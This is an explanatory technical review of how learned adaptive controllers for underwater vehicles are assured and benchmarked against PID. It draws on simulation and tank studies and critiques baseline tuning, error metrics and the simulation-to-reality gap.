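# Assuring learned adaptive controllers in underwater vehicles, aircraft and other autonomous vehicles

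## What a learned adaptive controller is and what assuring it means

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot submarine that runs without a human pilot. Many times a second, its controller compares where the vehicle is with where it should be and turns the difference into commands for thrusters or fins. It usually does this with a three-term formula, the PID law, whose coefficients an engineer chooses before launch. A learned adaptive controller uses a machine-learning model for part of the job, so that the control law changes when the current strengthens, the load shifts or a thruster weakens. Assuring such a controller means establishing good grounds for confidence that it will behave safely in the conditions it is intended for, which is much harder than showing that it kept the vehicle on course in a trial.

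### Holding depth with a PID controller

Suppose an AUV has to stay ten metres down. A pressure sensor measures the depth, and the controller subtracts the measurement from ten to get the error, e, which is positive when the vehicle is too shallow. From the error it computes a downward thrust, u. The vehicle moves, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. The PID law for the thrust is

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫e(τ)dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

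where the integral runs from the start of the dive to the present. The weights Kp, Ki and Kd are the proportional, integral and derivative gains. Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, describe the terms as the present, past and future of the error, since the derivative term extrapolates the error along its current slope. They also cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 98% of which used PID feedback.

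The BlueROV2 Heavy is a small eight-thruster vehicle, sold for remote piloting, that several research groups use as a test bed. *Knowledge-Distilled End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Smooth 6-DOF Thrust Control* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a plant model (the equations for how the vehicle responds) in which the vehicle has a mass of 11.2 kg and displaces about 11.35 litres of water. The net upward force on it is therefore about 1.4 newtons in fresh water and about 4.2 newtons in sea water, which is some 2.5% denser. A current of 0.6 metres per second that slopes upward at 8 degrees adds roughly 0.7 newtons of drag.

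With the proportional term alone and a gain of, say, 20 newtons per metre, the vehicle comes to rest where the thrust balances the upward force. In the sea with that current, this takes 4.9 newtons, which the controller produces only when the vehicle is nearly 25 cm too shallow, so it stays there for as long as the current lasts. A gain ten times larger would shrink the offset to 2.5 cm, but it would also amplify sensor noise. Position noise of 2 cm, the level Wen and colleagues assume, would then make the thrust jitter by about 4 newtons.

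The integral term removes the offset without a large gain. While any error remains, the accumulated sum grows, and the thrust grows with it until it reaches the full 4.9 newtons and the error is zero. Åström and Hägglund prove this briefly by supposing that the system settles with a nonzero error. The integral, and therefore the command, would then grow without limit, which contradicts the supposition. The proof holds only if a steady state exists. If the current keeps changing, the integral term lags behind it, and a thruster already at full power cannot supply any extra thrust the controller commands. Still, integral action adjusts to an unknown constant disturbance, and Åström and Hägglund remark that people sometimes call it adaptive for this reason. PID should therefore do well in a steady current, so outperforming it there is better evidence for a learned controller than outperforming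 a controller with no integral term, which shows rather little.

The derivative term acts as a brake, as Randeni (2026) shows for heading control in *Low-level Control Systems of AUVs*, with a rudder limited to 20 degrees either way. With a proportional gain (Kp) of 1.0, the vehicle swung past each new heading and back again; at 0.2 it overshot less. Adding a derivative gain of 0.5 nearly removed the overshoot. Raising that gain to 2.0 removed it, but the rudder then fluctuated heavily and a steady error appeared. An integral gain of 0.1 and a somewhat smaller derivative gain reduced the steady error.

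### Why one set of gains does not suit every condition

Gains that work depend on the vehicle and the water. For small movements around the target depth, a standard stability test says that the PID loop settles only if

Ki < Kp · (d + Kd) / m

where d is the linear drag and m the effective mass, which includes the water that the vehicle has to push along with it. For the BlueROV2 in Wen and colleagues' model, d is about 5.2 newton-seconds per metre and m about 25.8 kg. With Kp = 20 and Kd = 30 the limit on Ki is 27, so an integral gain of 20 is stable. Let the vehicle pick up a neutrally buoyant object of 10 kg. The limit drops to 19.7 (leaving aside the object's own drag), and the same gains now produce an oscillation that grows. Thruster delay, which the inequality omits, lowers the limit further.

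An engineer can choose a smaller Ki that keeps the vehicle stable with or without the load, but the vehicle then recovers more slowly whenever the current changes. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*, Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023) say they were motivated by this limitation, that a fixed controller must be overly cautious at some operating points to meet its specification at others. Torpedo-shaped AUVs are also difficult to control because they steer with fins, and Randeni explains that a fin on a stationary vehicle produces no hydrodynamic force. The force grows roughly with the square of speed, so a fin gain that suits cruising is too weak at low speed.

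Control engineers had answers to this long before neural networks became practical. Gain scheduling stores several sets of gains and selects among them by a measured quantity, such as speed for an AUV or altitude and Mach number for an aircraft. In model-reference adaptation, instead of storing sets of gains, the designer specifies an ideal response, called the reference model, and the controller adjusts its own parameters to shrink the gap between the vehicle's response and the ideal one. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to a 1958 scheme known as the MIT rule, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces this gap, the tracking error. Engineers wanted it for autopilots in high-performance aircraft, which constant gains would have confined to a small part of their flight envelope. The MIT rule could make a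 system unstable, and much of the later theory was developed to prevent that. In a simulated example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), the damping of a system falls a hundredfold partway through a run, and the adaptive controller retunes itself quickly enough to keep following the reference.

### Four designs under one name

Researchers use "learned adaptive control" for at least four arrangements, which differ in how much the trained model can do to the vehicle.

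In a gain-setting design, a neural network reads the vehicle's state and chooses the PID gains, while the PID law still computes the thrust. Chaffre and colleagues built such a controller for a BlueROV2. The designer can restrict the network to a range of permitted gains, which limits the harm a bad output can do but leaves open what happens when the gains change quickly.

A thruster-level policy works without a PID law. (In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions.) Wen and colleagues train a network that outputs eight numbers between −1 and 1, one for each thruster. To make it adapt, they first train a "teacher" that receives information no real vehicle has, such as its exact mass and drag and the true current. They then train a second network to reconstruct a compressed form of that information from the recent history of sensor readings and commands. When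 the current rises, the history changes, so the reconstruction and the thrust change too, while the network's weights stay fixed.

A learned correction is a term added to an ordinary model-based controller to compensate for errors in the plant model, such as underestimated drag. Vernade and colleagues describe the classical form, a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state that cancels the unmodelled part of the dynamics. Engineers can fit the weights beforehand and hold them constant, or let them change during the mission.

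The last arrangement is learning in operation, in which the controller updates its weights or parameters while the vehicle is running. In Vernade and colleagues' model-reference scheme, each update is proportional to the current tracking error and to the signal that the weight multiplies. This arrangement is defined by when learning happens, so it can overlap with the others. For example, a gain-setting network could also keep training at sea.

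Whether a controller's weights still change in use matters most for assurance. A frozen policy is a trained network whose weights stay fixed in use, although its outputs still respond to conditions. The gain-setting and thruster-level controllers described above are frozen. A learned correction may or may not be frozen, depending on how the engineers built it, and a controller that learns in operation is by definition not frozen.

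A frozen policy is a fixed function from measurements, including remembered ones if it has a memory, to commands. Every simulation run and sea trial adds evidence about the same function, and analysts can calculate what it does across whole ranges of inputs. However, a frozen policy can cope only with the kinds of change its training prepared it for. Retraining it between missions produces a new function and puts the old evidence in doubt. A controller that learns in operation changes continuously, so the one in use is no longer quite the one that was tested, and the evidence has to cover the update rule itself. An engineer might prove that no permitted sequence of updates can destabilise the vehicle, usually with a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that has to keep falling), or limit how far the weights can drift and keep a simpler controller ready to take over.

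### Training in simulation

Most of these learned policies are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The policy acts, the vehicle's state changes, and a reward function scores the result. Chaffre and colleagues use a very simple reward, which is 1 at the target and decays exponentially with distance from it. Wen and colleagues add terms for energy use and smooth thrust. Over many attempts, called episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward. Because that expectation is an average over episodes, a rare disaster lowers it only in proportion to the disaster's probability, unless the designer adds a penalty or constraint to give disasters more weight.

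Learning a policy takes too many attempts for most training to happen at sea. Chaffre and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes, and Wen and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated vehicles in parallel. A policy trained in simulation fits the simulator, and the difference between its behaviour there and on the physical vehicle is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Contributors to the gap include sensor noise, delay, turbulence and thrusters, whose force varies with propeller speed and the vehicle's motion. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, observe that most studies of learned underwater control validate the policy in the simulator it was trained in. Running more episodes in that simulator cannot reveal the gap.

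The common remedy is domain randomisation, which means training in many variants of the simulated vehicle and its surroundings so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of values. Wen and colleagues vary mass, volume and drag by up to 20% either way, some added-mass terms by 50%, and the mean current between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second. *Learning to Swim* (2024) describes tests of thruster-level policies on a simulated vehicle with 1.5 litres less volume than the training model and its centre of buoyancy 20 cm ahead of its centre of mass. Some randomisation improved performance on this vehicle, but beyond a point more randomisation made it worse. The suggested explanation is that the policy learns one cautious average behaviour for all variants instead of adapting to each, which would bring back the problem with fixed gains. Randomisation also provides no evidence about conditions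 outside the ranges used, such as a mean current of one metre per second in Wen and colleagues' case.

### Verification, validation and assurance

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as providing justified confidence that a system has the properties required of it. An assurance case sets out that justification as a structured argument with supporting evidence. Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation, which people often group together as "V&V". Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification, and any model behind it, fits the real vehicle and its job.

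*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, says that many specifications take an assumption/guarantee form: if certain conditions hold, the system is guaranteed to behave in a certain way. For the depth-holding AUV, a specification might state that the depth error never exceeds 30 cm as long as the current stays below 0.6 metres per second and the mass within 20% of 11.2 kg. Verification means proving that the guarantee follows from the conditions, under the plant model. That proof can be correct even if the model is poor, so validation checks whether the model resembles the vehicle, whether currents at the site do stay below 0.6 metres per second, and whether 30 cm is a safe margin there.

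Conditions can also stop holding halfway through a dive. Runtime monitoring uses software to check, during operation, whether a property or an assumption is still true. In the example, the monitor might estimate the current and raise an alarm as the estimate nears 0.6. The monitor reports when the guarantee no longer applies, but it doesn't improve the controller, and something else has to act on the report.

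Good average tracking is different from a promise of this sort. Tracking studies usually report a root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. On an hour-long survey 50 cm above the seabed, one controller might hold depth to within 2 cm except for ten seconds on the bottom, giving an RMSE of 3.3 cm. Another might always be exactly 5 cm off, giving an RMSE of 5 cm, but never touch the seabed. The first has the lower RMSE, but an operator who wants to avoid losing the vehicle would choose the second.

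Real evaluations have the same problem. In a simulated station-keeping test, Wen and colleagues counted a run as successful if the vehicle settled to within 2 cm and 2 degrees of its target. A baseline policy without the teacher's extra information had high average final accuracy but succeeded in 87.6% of runs. They computed settling time only over successful runs, so that figure excludes the 12.4% that failed. Another policy, trained with a different algorithm, lost control of the vehicle in several runs and let it drift to the edge of the simulated workspace.

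Part of the reason is cultural. Vernade and colleagues write that control theorists expect a formal guarantee of stability or safety before they consider a contribution valuable, while reinforcement-learning researchers measure success by performance on benchmarks. Learned controllers for vehicles draw on both traditions, but the main results reported for them are mostly benchmark scores.

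## Simulation studies comparing learned controllers with PID

Researchers mostly compare learned controllers with PID in simulation, where they can repeat a manoeuvre hundreds of times without risking a vehicle. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the best learned controller usually reached its target sooner or followed it more closely than PID did. The advantage ranged from 1.5% to nearly fivefold, and much of that variation came from how the researchers tuned the PID controller and which measure they chose.

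### Reaching a target quickly or cheaply

In *Toward 6-DOF Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Energy-Aware Position Control* (2025), Boré, Rodríguez-Martínez and colleagues trained two policies for a simulated MOLA, an eight-thruster research AUV that can move along and rotate about all three axes. Twenty times a second, each policy takes in the vehicle's position error, attitude error and velocity, plus the previous command to each thruster, and outputs eight new commands. The reward for the "high-performance" policy penalizes position error, attitude error and abrupt changes in the commands. The reward for the "energy-aware" policy also penalizes the size of the commands.

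The team then ran both policies and a PID controller from 729 starting poses, covering all combinations of three values for each of the six position and angle coordinates. The vehicle started up to five metres from the target along each horizontal axis and rotated by up to 90 degrees. The PID controller was a strong baseline because the team had fine-tuned its 36 gains and it had been tested on the physical vehicle in a tank.

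| Result over 729 runs | PID | High-performance policy | Energy-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean settling time | 15.67 s | 8.28 s | 21.95 s |
| Standard deviation of settling time | 9.52 s | 1.95 s | 11.15 s |
| RMSE, horizontal (x / y) | 0.99 / 1.01 m | 0.96 / 1.00 m | 1.14 / 1.18 m |
| RMSE, vertical | 0.50 m | 0.36 m | 0.42 m |
| RMSE, attitude | 0.36 rad | 0.32 rad | 0.41 rad |
| Average power compared with PID | – | 10% more | 30% less |

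Settling time is how long the vehicle takes to get close to its target and stay there. The high-performance policy roughly halved it and was much more consistent from one start to another, yet its horizontal RMSE is almost the same as PID's. This can happen because RMSE squares the errors, so the first few seconds, when the vehicle is still metres away, dominate the result. One second at an error of 5 m adds 25 to the running sum of squares, while ten seconds at 20 cm add only 0.4. A controller can therefore be slow over the last stretch with almost no increase in RMSE. For the same reason, these RMSE figures are a poor measure of how steadily the vehicle holds its position once it has arrived.

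The energy-aware policy used 30% less power than PID and had a smaller vertical error, but its horizontal errors were 15% and 17% larger and it took 40% longer to settle. Its energy savings would depend on the mission, because energy is power multiplied by time. If the vehicle spends a fixed period at each target, the policy would use 30% less energy. If the vehicle leaves for the next target as soon as it has settled, the saving nearly disappears, because relative power multiplied by settling time is 15.4 (0.70 × 21.95) for the policy and 15.67 for PID. The high-performance policy would use the least energy in this case, at 9.1 (1.10 × 8.28). These estimates are rough because they assume that the vehicle draws the same average power on its way to the target.

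Boré and colleagues tested manoeuvring from many starting points but don't describe any current or change of load. Their results therefore don't show whether either policy would adapt to a current that PID's integral term would cancel.

### Following a pipeline

Chin and colleagues compared four learned policies with PID and five other conventional controllers on a simulated BlueROV2 Heavy. The vehicle had to follow a 10 m, L-shaped pipeline from 1.2 m away. A run failed if the vehicle came within 1.0 m of the pipe, hit a rock or the seabed, tipped past 75 degrees, left the area or ran out of time. Each controller made 30 runs, with the rocks in slightly different places. The team built the scene for Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, but computed the scores with a separate program that solves the same equations of motion.

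Two of the conventional controllers use the plant model directly. Feedback linearisation calculates and cancels the forces of drag, buoyancy and rotation, which leaves a simple system for proportional and derivative terms to control. Model predictive control simulates many short sequences of commands, applies the first command of the best one and then plans again. PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3 in the table are the reinforcement-learning algorithms that produced the four learned policies.

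| Controller | Runs completed | RMSE | Mean squared thruster command |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (learned) | 100% | 0.142 m | 0.230 |
| PPO (learned) | 100% | 0.146 m | 0.330 |
| DDPG (learned) | 63% | 0.375 m | 0.758 |
| TD3 (learned) | 0% | 0.055 m | 0.138 |
| PID | 100% | 0.215 m | 0.409 |
| Feedback linearisation | 100% | 0.231 m | 0.372 |
| Model predictive control | 80% | 0.177 m | 0.448 |

The TRPO policy had an RMSE about a third lower than PID's and used gentler commands. The two did equally well at completing the route safely, which an inspection company would care about most.

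TD3 had the lowest RMSE but did not finish the route. Its policy followed the straight half of the pipe almost perfectly, then stopped at the corner and stayed there until time ran out. The RMSE covers only the part of the route that the vehicle travelled, so it leaves out the half after the corner.

Control effort, which measures how hard the thrusters work, can mislead in a similar way. Chin and colleagues added up the squared commands over one run. Among the learned policies, DDPG had the lowest total, 5.9, because its vehicle tipped over after 1.1 seconds. TD3 had the highest, 15.7, because it kept thrusting gently at the corner for 52 seconds. PPO finished the route in 6.9 seconds with a total of 11.8.

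The team also found that an early version of its scoring rewarded cutting the corner, because it measured progress by projecting the vehicle's position onto the nearest stretch of pipe. The scoring credited one run with 9.31 m of the route, although the vehicle never came closer than 1.86 m to the corner. The team fixed this before the comparison. Learned policies are particularly likely to exploit such faults, because training pushes them towards whatever raises the score.

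Chin and colleagues write that feedback linearisation matched or exceeded the accuracy of PPO and TRPO, but their own figures contradict this. Feedback linearisation did slightly worse than PID, even though it had an exact model of the simulated vehicle, and it swings wide at the corner in the plotted paths. Each learned policy came from a single training run. Repeated runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies, so TD3's failure may not be typical of the algorithm.

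### Training to a power budget

The energy-aware policy for MOLA balanced accuracy against energy through a weight in its reward. Such a weight has no physical units, so the designer learns how much power the policy draws only after training it. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set a budget in watts instead. Training maximises the task reward on the condition that average thruster power stays below the budget, d. The algorithm charges the policy a price, λ, for power, and after each batch of simulated runs it adjusts the price:

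λ ← λ + η · (P − d)

where P is the average power in the batch and η a small step size. If the policy overspends, power becomes more expensive, and if it underspends, power becomes cheaper.

Across three simulated vehicles and four tasks, the budgeted policies used 14% to 65% less power than policies trained on the task alone. In most cases they completed the task about as often. The clear exception was hovering with a vehicle that can tilt its propellers, where power fell from 1,908 to 751 watts and the success rate fell from 71% to 56%. A policy with a fixed energy weight did worse on both counts in that task, at 2,029 watts and 18%. (The paper gives ten evaluation runs per setting, which cannot produce a rate of 71%, so the number of runs behind these percentages is unclear.)

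Wang and colleagues did not include a PID controller, so their results do not show an advantage over PID. Their baseline was a policy rewarded only for accuracy, and they point out that such policies tend to oscillate and waste energy. A well-damped PID controller might not have wasted that energy, so the 65% is not comparable with the 30% that Boré and colleagues measured against PID.

### Learning to tune a conventional controller

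The gain-setting design keeps the PID law and uses a network to set its gains. *Adaptive trajectory controller design for unmanned surface vehicles based on SAC-PID* (Guan, Xi and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a simulated surface vessel with three PID loops. The network sets nine gains, each between 0 and 5, at 200 points along the route. The paper compares this controller with PID using fixed gains from two standard methods, Ziegler–Nichols and lambda tuning.

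On the path used for training, the average error was 26.1 m with the learned gains and 26.5 m with Ziegler–Nichols, an improvement of 1.5%. On a simulated stretch of Japanese coast with wind and waves at one turn, the average error was 14.5 m with the learned gains, 27.9 m with lambda tuning and 70.0 m with Ziegler–Nichols. PID's error on the coastal route was therefore 1.9 or 4.8 times as large, depending on the tuning method. Ziegler–Nichols did better than lambda tuning on the training path but worse on the coastal route, so neither is reliably the stronger baseline.

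Learning did not always help. A different reinforcement-learning algorithm in the same role had an average error of 33.5 m on the training path, worse than both recipes. Guan and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for good fixed gains, and it did worst of all, at 47.9 m. This is odd, because a search that minimised this error over a range that included the Ziegler–Nichols gains should have done at least as well as Ziegler–Nichols. The search was probably optimising something else, or it got stuck in a local optimum.

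A test with a sudden 30-degree change of heading shows a trade-off between speed and overshoot. Overshoot is how far the vessel swings past its new heading, as a percentage of the change. With high gains the vessel turns quickly but overshoots, as in Randeni's rudder tests, while more damping slows the turn. The two recipes settled fairly quickly with large overshoot, and the genetic algorithm's gains gave little overshoot but settled slowly. The learned gains did well on both speed and overshoot, but they left a steady error of 0.4%, more than the conventionally tuned PID controllers did.

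Guan and colleagues measured error as the distance from the vessel to the point where it should have been at that moment, so a vessel that is on the route but running late still has an error. They note that the method with the largest average error was not the one that let the vessel stray furthest from the route. An operator trying to avoid rocks would want to know the distance from the route, while one meeting another ship at a set time would want the timed error.

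*Improved Integral Sliding Mode Control for AUV Trajectory Tracking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to tune a sliding-mode controller. Sliding-mode control combines the error and its rate of change into one quantity and applies strong corrections to bring it to zero. It resists disturbances well, but its commands can switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out thrusters. In a simulated spiral dive, the standard deviation of the error was on average 18.8% lower than with conventional sliding-mode control across twelve position, angle and velocity measurements. It was higher for three of the twelve: roll, roll rate and pitch rate.

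That average has two problems. Standard deviation ignores any constant error, so a vehicle that is always exactly one metre off course has a standard deviation of zero. The heading result, which contributes the most to the average, also looks like an artefact. The conventional controller's largest heading error is given as 6.27 radians, or 359 degrees, which is the same as an error of one degree in the other direction. Without heading, the average improvement is about 13%. Zhang and colleagues did not test PID.

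### Whether the baselines were strong enough

Reinforcement learning is a thorough tuning procedure. Chin and colleagues trained their PPO and TRPO policies for 20 million simulated steps each, and the software kept the version with the best record of completed runs. They tuned the PID gains separately for each axis and don't describe any automated search. Zhang and colleagues gave their conventional controller the same values as the new one for every parameter the two shared. They call this fair, but values that suit one control law may not suit another. A fairer comparison would tune the PID gains using the same simulator, the same score and a similar number of runs. The learned controllers would probably keep some of their advantage, since a network can respond in ways that a weighted sum of three terms cannot, but these studies don't show how much.

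A result in the pipeline study supports this suspicion. Chin and colleagues also trained a small network to copy the PID controller, and its RMSE was 0.211 m, compared with 0.215 m for PID. Because a network trained to imitate PID performed almost the same as PID, the advantage of PPO and TRPO probably owes a lot to their having been optimised for the task. The study calls the copy an "adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system", although its parameters stay fixed in use.

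None of these studies compares learned controllers with classical adaptive methods such as gain scheduling and model-reference adaptation, which are the natural baselines for testing whether learning helps a vehicle cope with change. Only Chin and colleagues included model predictive control. They deliberately limited its computing time for planning, which they say may understate what it can do. However, it planned with the simulator's exact equations, which it would not have at sea.

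*Ocean Diviner* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that its learned system outperforms conventional methods at collecting data from underwater sensors. In its tests, however, PID is compared only with another hand-designed control law, with each serving as the inner loop beneath the same learned planner. With PID, the vehicles collected 16% less data in rough conditions but used 29% less power, so they collected more data per watt. *Exploration of the Applicability of Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control* (Ariza Ramirez, Leong and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a policy that needed few simulated trials and tracked a path better than a PID controller did.

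### Disturbances and the simulator

Learned adaptive control is meant to cope with changing conditions, so the mild disturbances in these tests are a serious weakness. Chin and colleagues left out currents, and Boré and colleagues appear to have done the same. Guan and colleagues' coastal test had waves of 15 cm and a wind of 0.45 metres per second, which is nearly calm. Zhang and colleagues trained their controller without disturbances and tested it with them, which is a sound way to test generalisation. But the sideways and forward forces they added never exceeded about 1 newton, while the drag coefficients they list imply a drag of roughly 23 newtons at the speed the spiral requires.

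A more informative test would train the policy in currents of up to, say, 0.6 metres per second, then raise the current to 0.8 or add a load halfway through a run. The PID gains would need to be tuned for the same range of currents used in training. If the learned controller still outperformed PID, that would be decent evidence that it adapts.

Simulation lets researchers compare controllers under identical conditions, which is impossible at sea, and cheaply reject bad ones, such as the DDPG policy that kept tipping its vehicle over. But a better score in simulation shows only that one controller did better under one plant model. The ranking could change on a physical vehicle, and the simulation-to-reality gap would probably affect the learned policy more. When Boré and colleagues ran their comparison, MOLA's PID controller had already worked in a tank, but they left physical trials of the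 two learned policies for later.

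## Tank and sea trials of learned underwater controllers

Boré and colleagues left water trials for later, but other groups have run learned controllers on physical vehicles. Most of them trained the controller entirely in simulation and found that it worked on the vehicle without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. It is less clear how much better these controllers are than PID, because the largest reported advantage comes from a tank trial whose PID controller behaved strangely, and an ocean trial published in 2026 compared learned policies only with one another.

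### Turning network outputs into PID gains

The tank trial is by Chaffre and colleagues, whose network sets the gains of a PID law on a BlueROV2 Heavy. For each of the vehicle's six directions of motion (three translations and three rotations), the network outputs three positive numbers, τ1, τ2 and τ3, which makes 18 in all. These are time constants, and they describe how quickly an error should die away. A fixed formula converts each set of three into gains:

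Kp = (τ1 + τ2 + τ3) / (τ1τ2τ3)

Ki = 1 / (τ1τ2τ3)

Kd = (τ1τ2 + τ1τ3 + τ2τ3) / (τ1τ2τ3)

The formula comes from pole placement, a standard technique. For an idealised vehicle with unit mass and no drag, the PID loop's behaviour depends on the roots, or poles, of λ³ + Kd·λ² + Kp·λ + Ki. The gains above put those roots at −1/τ1, −1/τ2 and −1/τ3. All three are negative, so any error decays, but a separate proof is needed to show that the real loop stays stable while the gains keep changing.

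If all three time constants are 1, the gains are Kp = 3, Ki = 1 and Kd = 3. Halving the time constants gives Kp = 12, Ki = 8 and Kd = 6. The integral gain grows eightfold while the derivative gain only doubles, so a modest change in the network's output can make the controller much more forceful against a steady current. Chaffre and colleagues chose time constants because a designer can derive limits on them from a requirement such as "settle within 10 seconds", which is difficult for gains.

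The network takes 120 inputs: 40 quantities from the present time step, the same 40 from the step before, and the differences between them. The 40 quantities include the vehicle's orientation, velocity, acceleration and distance from its target, and the network's previous outputs. No sensor measures the water current, so the network has to infer it from how the vehicle moves.

Chaffre and colleagues trained the network with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for doing the task, so that it goes on trying alternatives. Each episode had an equal chance of having no current, a steady current or a current that changed partway through. The 5,000 episodes took about four hours. (The thesis behind the paper, Chaffre (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Sim-to-Real Transfer for Adaptive Control of AUV*, has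 the same results but gives 3,000 episodes.)

The simulated vehicle only approximated the real one. Its mass, drag and other coefficients came from *6-DoF Modelling and Control of a Remotely Operated Vehicle* (Wu, 2018), a master's thesis at the same university. Wu had planned to measure them in a tank, but the vehicle arrived late, so the thesis combines the manufacturer's specifications with published data for an older model.

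### Holding nine positions in a tank

In the tank, the vehicle had to hold nine setpoints in turn, each for about 45 seconds. All were two metres deep and within half a metre of a central point. An underwater camera tracked a marker on top of the vehicle, and together with the onboard sensors it gave the position to within about 5 mm, much better than an AUV would get at sea. To make a current, the team fixed two thrusters to the camera's frame, each pushing with about 8 newtons. The paper doesn't give the current's speed. Each controller ran ten sessions in still water and ten with the current, about 280 minutes in total.

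| Average over nine setpoints | Fixed-gain PID | Learned gains |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, still water | 0.127 | 0.054 |
| RMSE, with current | 0.364 | 0.098 |
| Control effort, still water | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| Control effort, with current | 0.142 | 0.160 |

The learned controller's RMSE was 2.35 times smaller in still water and 3.72 times smaller with the current. It had the lower error at every setpoint in both conditions, and with the current its errors also varied about a third as much. (Chaffre and colleagues define the distance to a setpoint by combining metres of position with radians of heading, so an error of 0.364 is not exactly 36 cm.)

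The learned controller used more thruster effort, but the paper's figures for the increase are inconsistent. The text reports 15% more effort in still water and 9% more in the current. For still water, averaging the ratios at the nine setpoints gives 15%, while comparing the overall averages gives 9%. For the current, both methods give 12%, so the 9% in the text may be a misplaced still-water figure. Effort is measured as a sum of absolute commands, which is only a rough proxy for energy.

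### Why the PID controller did so badly in the current

The PID controller's error in the current is surprising because integral action should remove a steady offset, as Chaffre and colleagues note when they introduce the control law. The error of 0.364 was larger than the 32 cm between most neighbouring setpoints.

Movement between setpoints doesn't explain the PID controller's large error in the current. Before each session, the team had the vehicle hold the first setpoint for an extra 45 seconds, so it was already in place when measurement began, yet the PID controller's RMSE at that setpoint was 0.372, slightly above its average. Weak thrusters don't explain the error either, because the learned controller held the same vehicle in the same current with 12% more effort. The PID controller should have pushed much harder as it accumulated such a large error. Its error nearly tripled when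 the current came on, but its effort rose by only 5%, if the paper normalised effort in the same way in both conditions.

The most likely explanation is that the integral gain was far too small. Chaffre and colleagues don't list the PID gains. They call them optimal, attribute them to robust control theory and cite Wu's thesis as the source. But Wu tuned the gains in simulation with the Ziegler–Nichols method, and the thesis contains two controllers. One is a conventional PID controller with an integral gain of 0.2 for forward motion. The other is a "model-based" PID controller, which calculates most of the required force from a plant model and uses the PID terms only for small corrections. Its integral gain is 0.001, which is enough in Wu's simulation because the controller receives the speed of the current. Nobody measured that speed in the tank.

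Chaffre and colleagues call their baseline model-based, so it may well have used the smaller gain. With that gain, a constant error of 0.36 metres would make the integral term add only 0.00036 newtons of thrust each second. In Wu's plant model, a head-on current of 0.25 metres per second pushes on the vehicle with about 2.1 newtons. The integral term would need about 100 minutes to cancel that force, but a session lasted seven minutes. With the conventional controller's gain of 0.2, it would need about 30 seconds.

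This is an inference from two documents, and the tank controller may have used other gains. But the still-water result also suggests that the PID controller was poorly tuned. With no current to adapt to, a well-tuned fixed controller should come close to an adaptive one, but the PID error was more than twice as large. Chaffre and colleagues say the learned controller succeeded in the current because it raised its proportional and integral gains, which an engineer could have done by hand.

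They could have tested this by recording the gains that the network chose, averaging them, and running a PID controller with its gains fixed at those averages. Any remaining advantage for the network would be due to adaptation. The test would have taken another 140 minutes in the tank. The trial is still good evidence that a gain-setting network can transfer from a rough simulator to a real vehicle, but without this test, the factor of 3.72 is probably a poor guide to what adaptation adds to a well-tuned PID controller.

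### Fast training and steady offsets

Training has become much faster since then. *Learning to Swim* reports training times of 10 to 20 minutes for a policy that commands the thrusters directly, with 2,048 vehicles simulated in parallel. *Sim2Swim* (2025) trained a velocity controller in three minutes, and the controller then performed agile manoeuvres in a pool with the vehicle in several configurations. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) describes a controller that trained in under two minutes, then tracked trajectories and rejected disturbances on a real vehicle. A team can now train a new policy in less time than one of Chaffre and colleagues' tank sessions took, so testing accounts for most of the time and cost.

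The vehicle in *Learning to Swim* was CUREE, a six-thruster AUV built for studying coral reefs. It carried a sensor payload whose effect on balance and buoyancy the team had not measured. In a small tank, the policy kept the vehicle above a marker on the floor and returned it there each time a person dragged it aside with a stick. Hand-written code around the network contributed to this result. The code limited the position error passed to the policy to the range covered in training, and smoothed large jumps in the desired orientation because the simulator had left out motor delays. The trial is therefore evidence about the policy and that code together.

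The policy also settled slightly away from its target, most visibly in pitch and sideways position. *Learning to Swim* attributes this to the cautious average behaviour that domain randomisation produces. Such an offset can arise because the network receives only the present state and has no memory, so it always gives the same command for the same state. A vehicle that floats upwards or tilts to one side will then settle off target, as it would under a proportional controller without an integral term, unless training happened to give the network exactly the right thrust at zero error.

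*Learning to Swim* presents the result as comparable to PID, but it describes its PID controller as "naively and manually tuned" and compares the two only through plotted responses to pushes by hand. A brief push tests whether a controller recovers but not whether it adapts to a lasting change, and the steady offset suggests that this controller may adapt poorly.

An integral term fixes steady-state errors, and *CORL-AUV* (Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Sim2Swim* team added one to its learned controller to do this. The paper also describes the strongest energy result against PID in water: in 2025, Sufán and Troni's Swim4Real controller used 39% less energy than PID in position and orientation tests on a physical AUV. Swim4Real was designed for energy efficiency. Learned control doesn't save energy by itself, since Chaffre and colleagues' network, which was rewarded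 only for closeness to the target, worked the thrusters harder than PID did.

### Three drag models in the ocean

Roche and colleagues trained the same kind of thruster-level policy in simulation with three drag models, then tested the resulting policies in water. Such a policy learns from simulated drag, which is difficult to calculate for a box-shaped vehicle that moves and turns in all directions.

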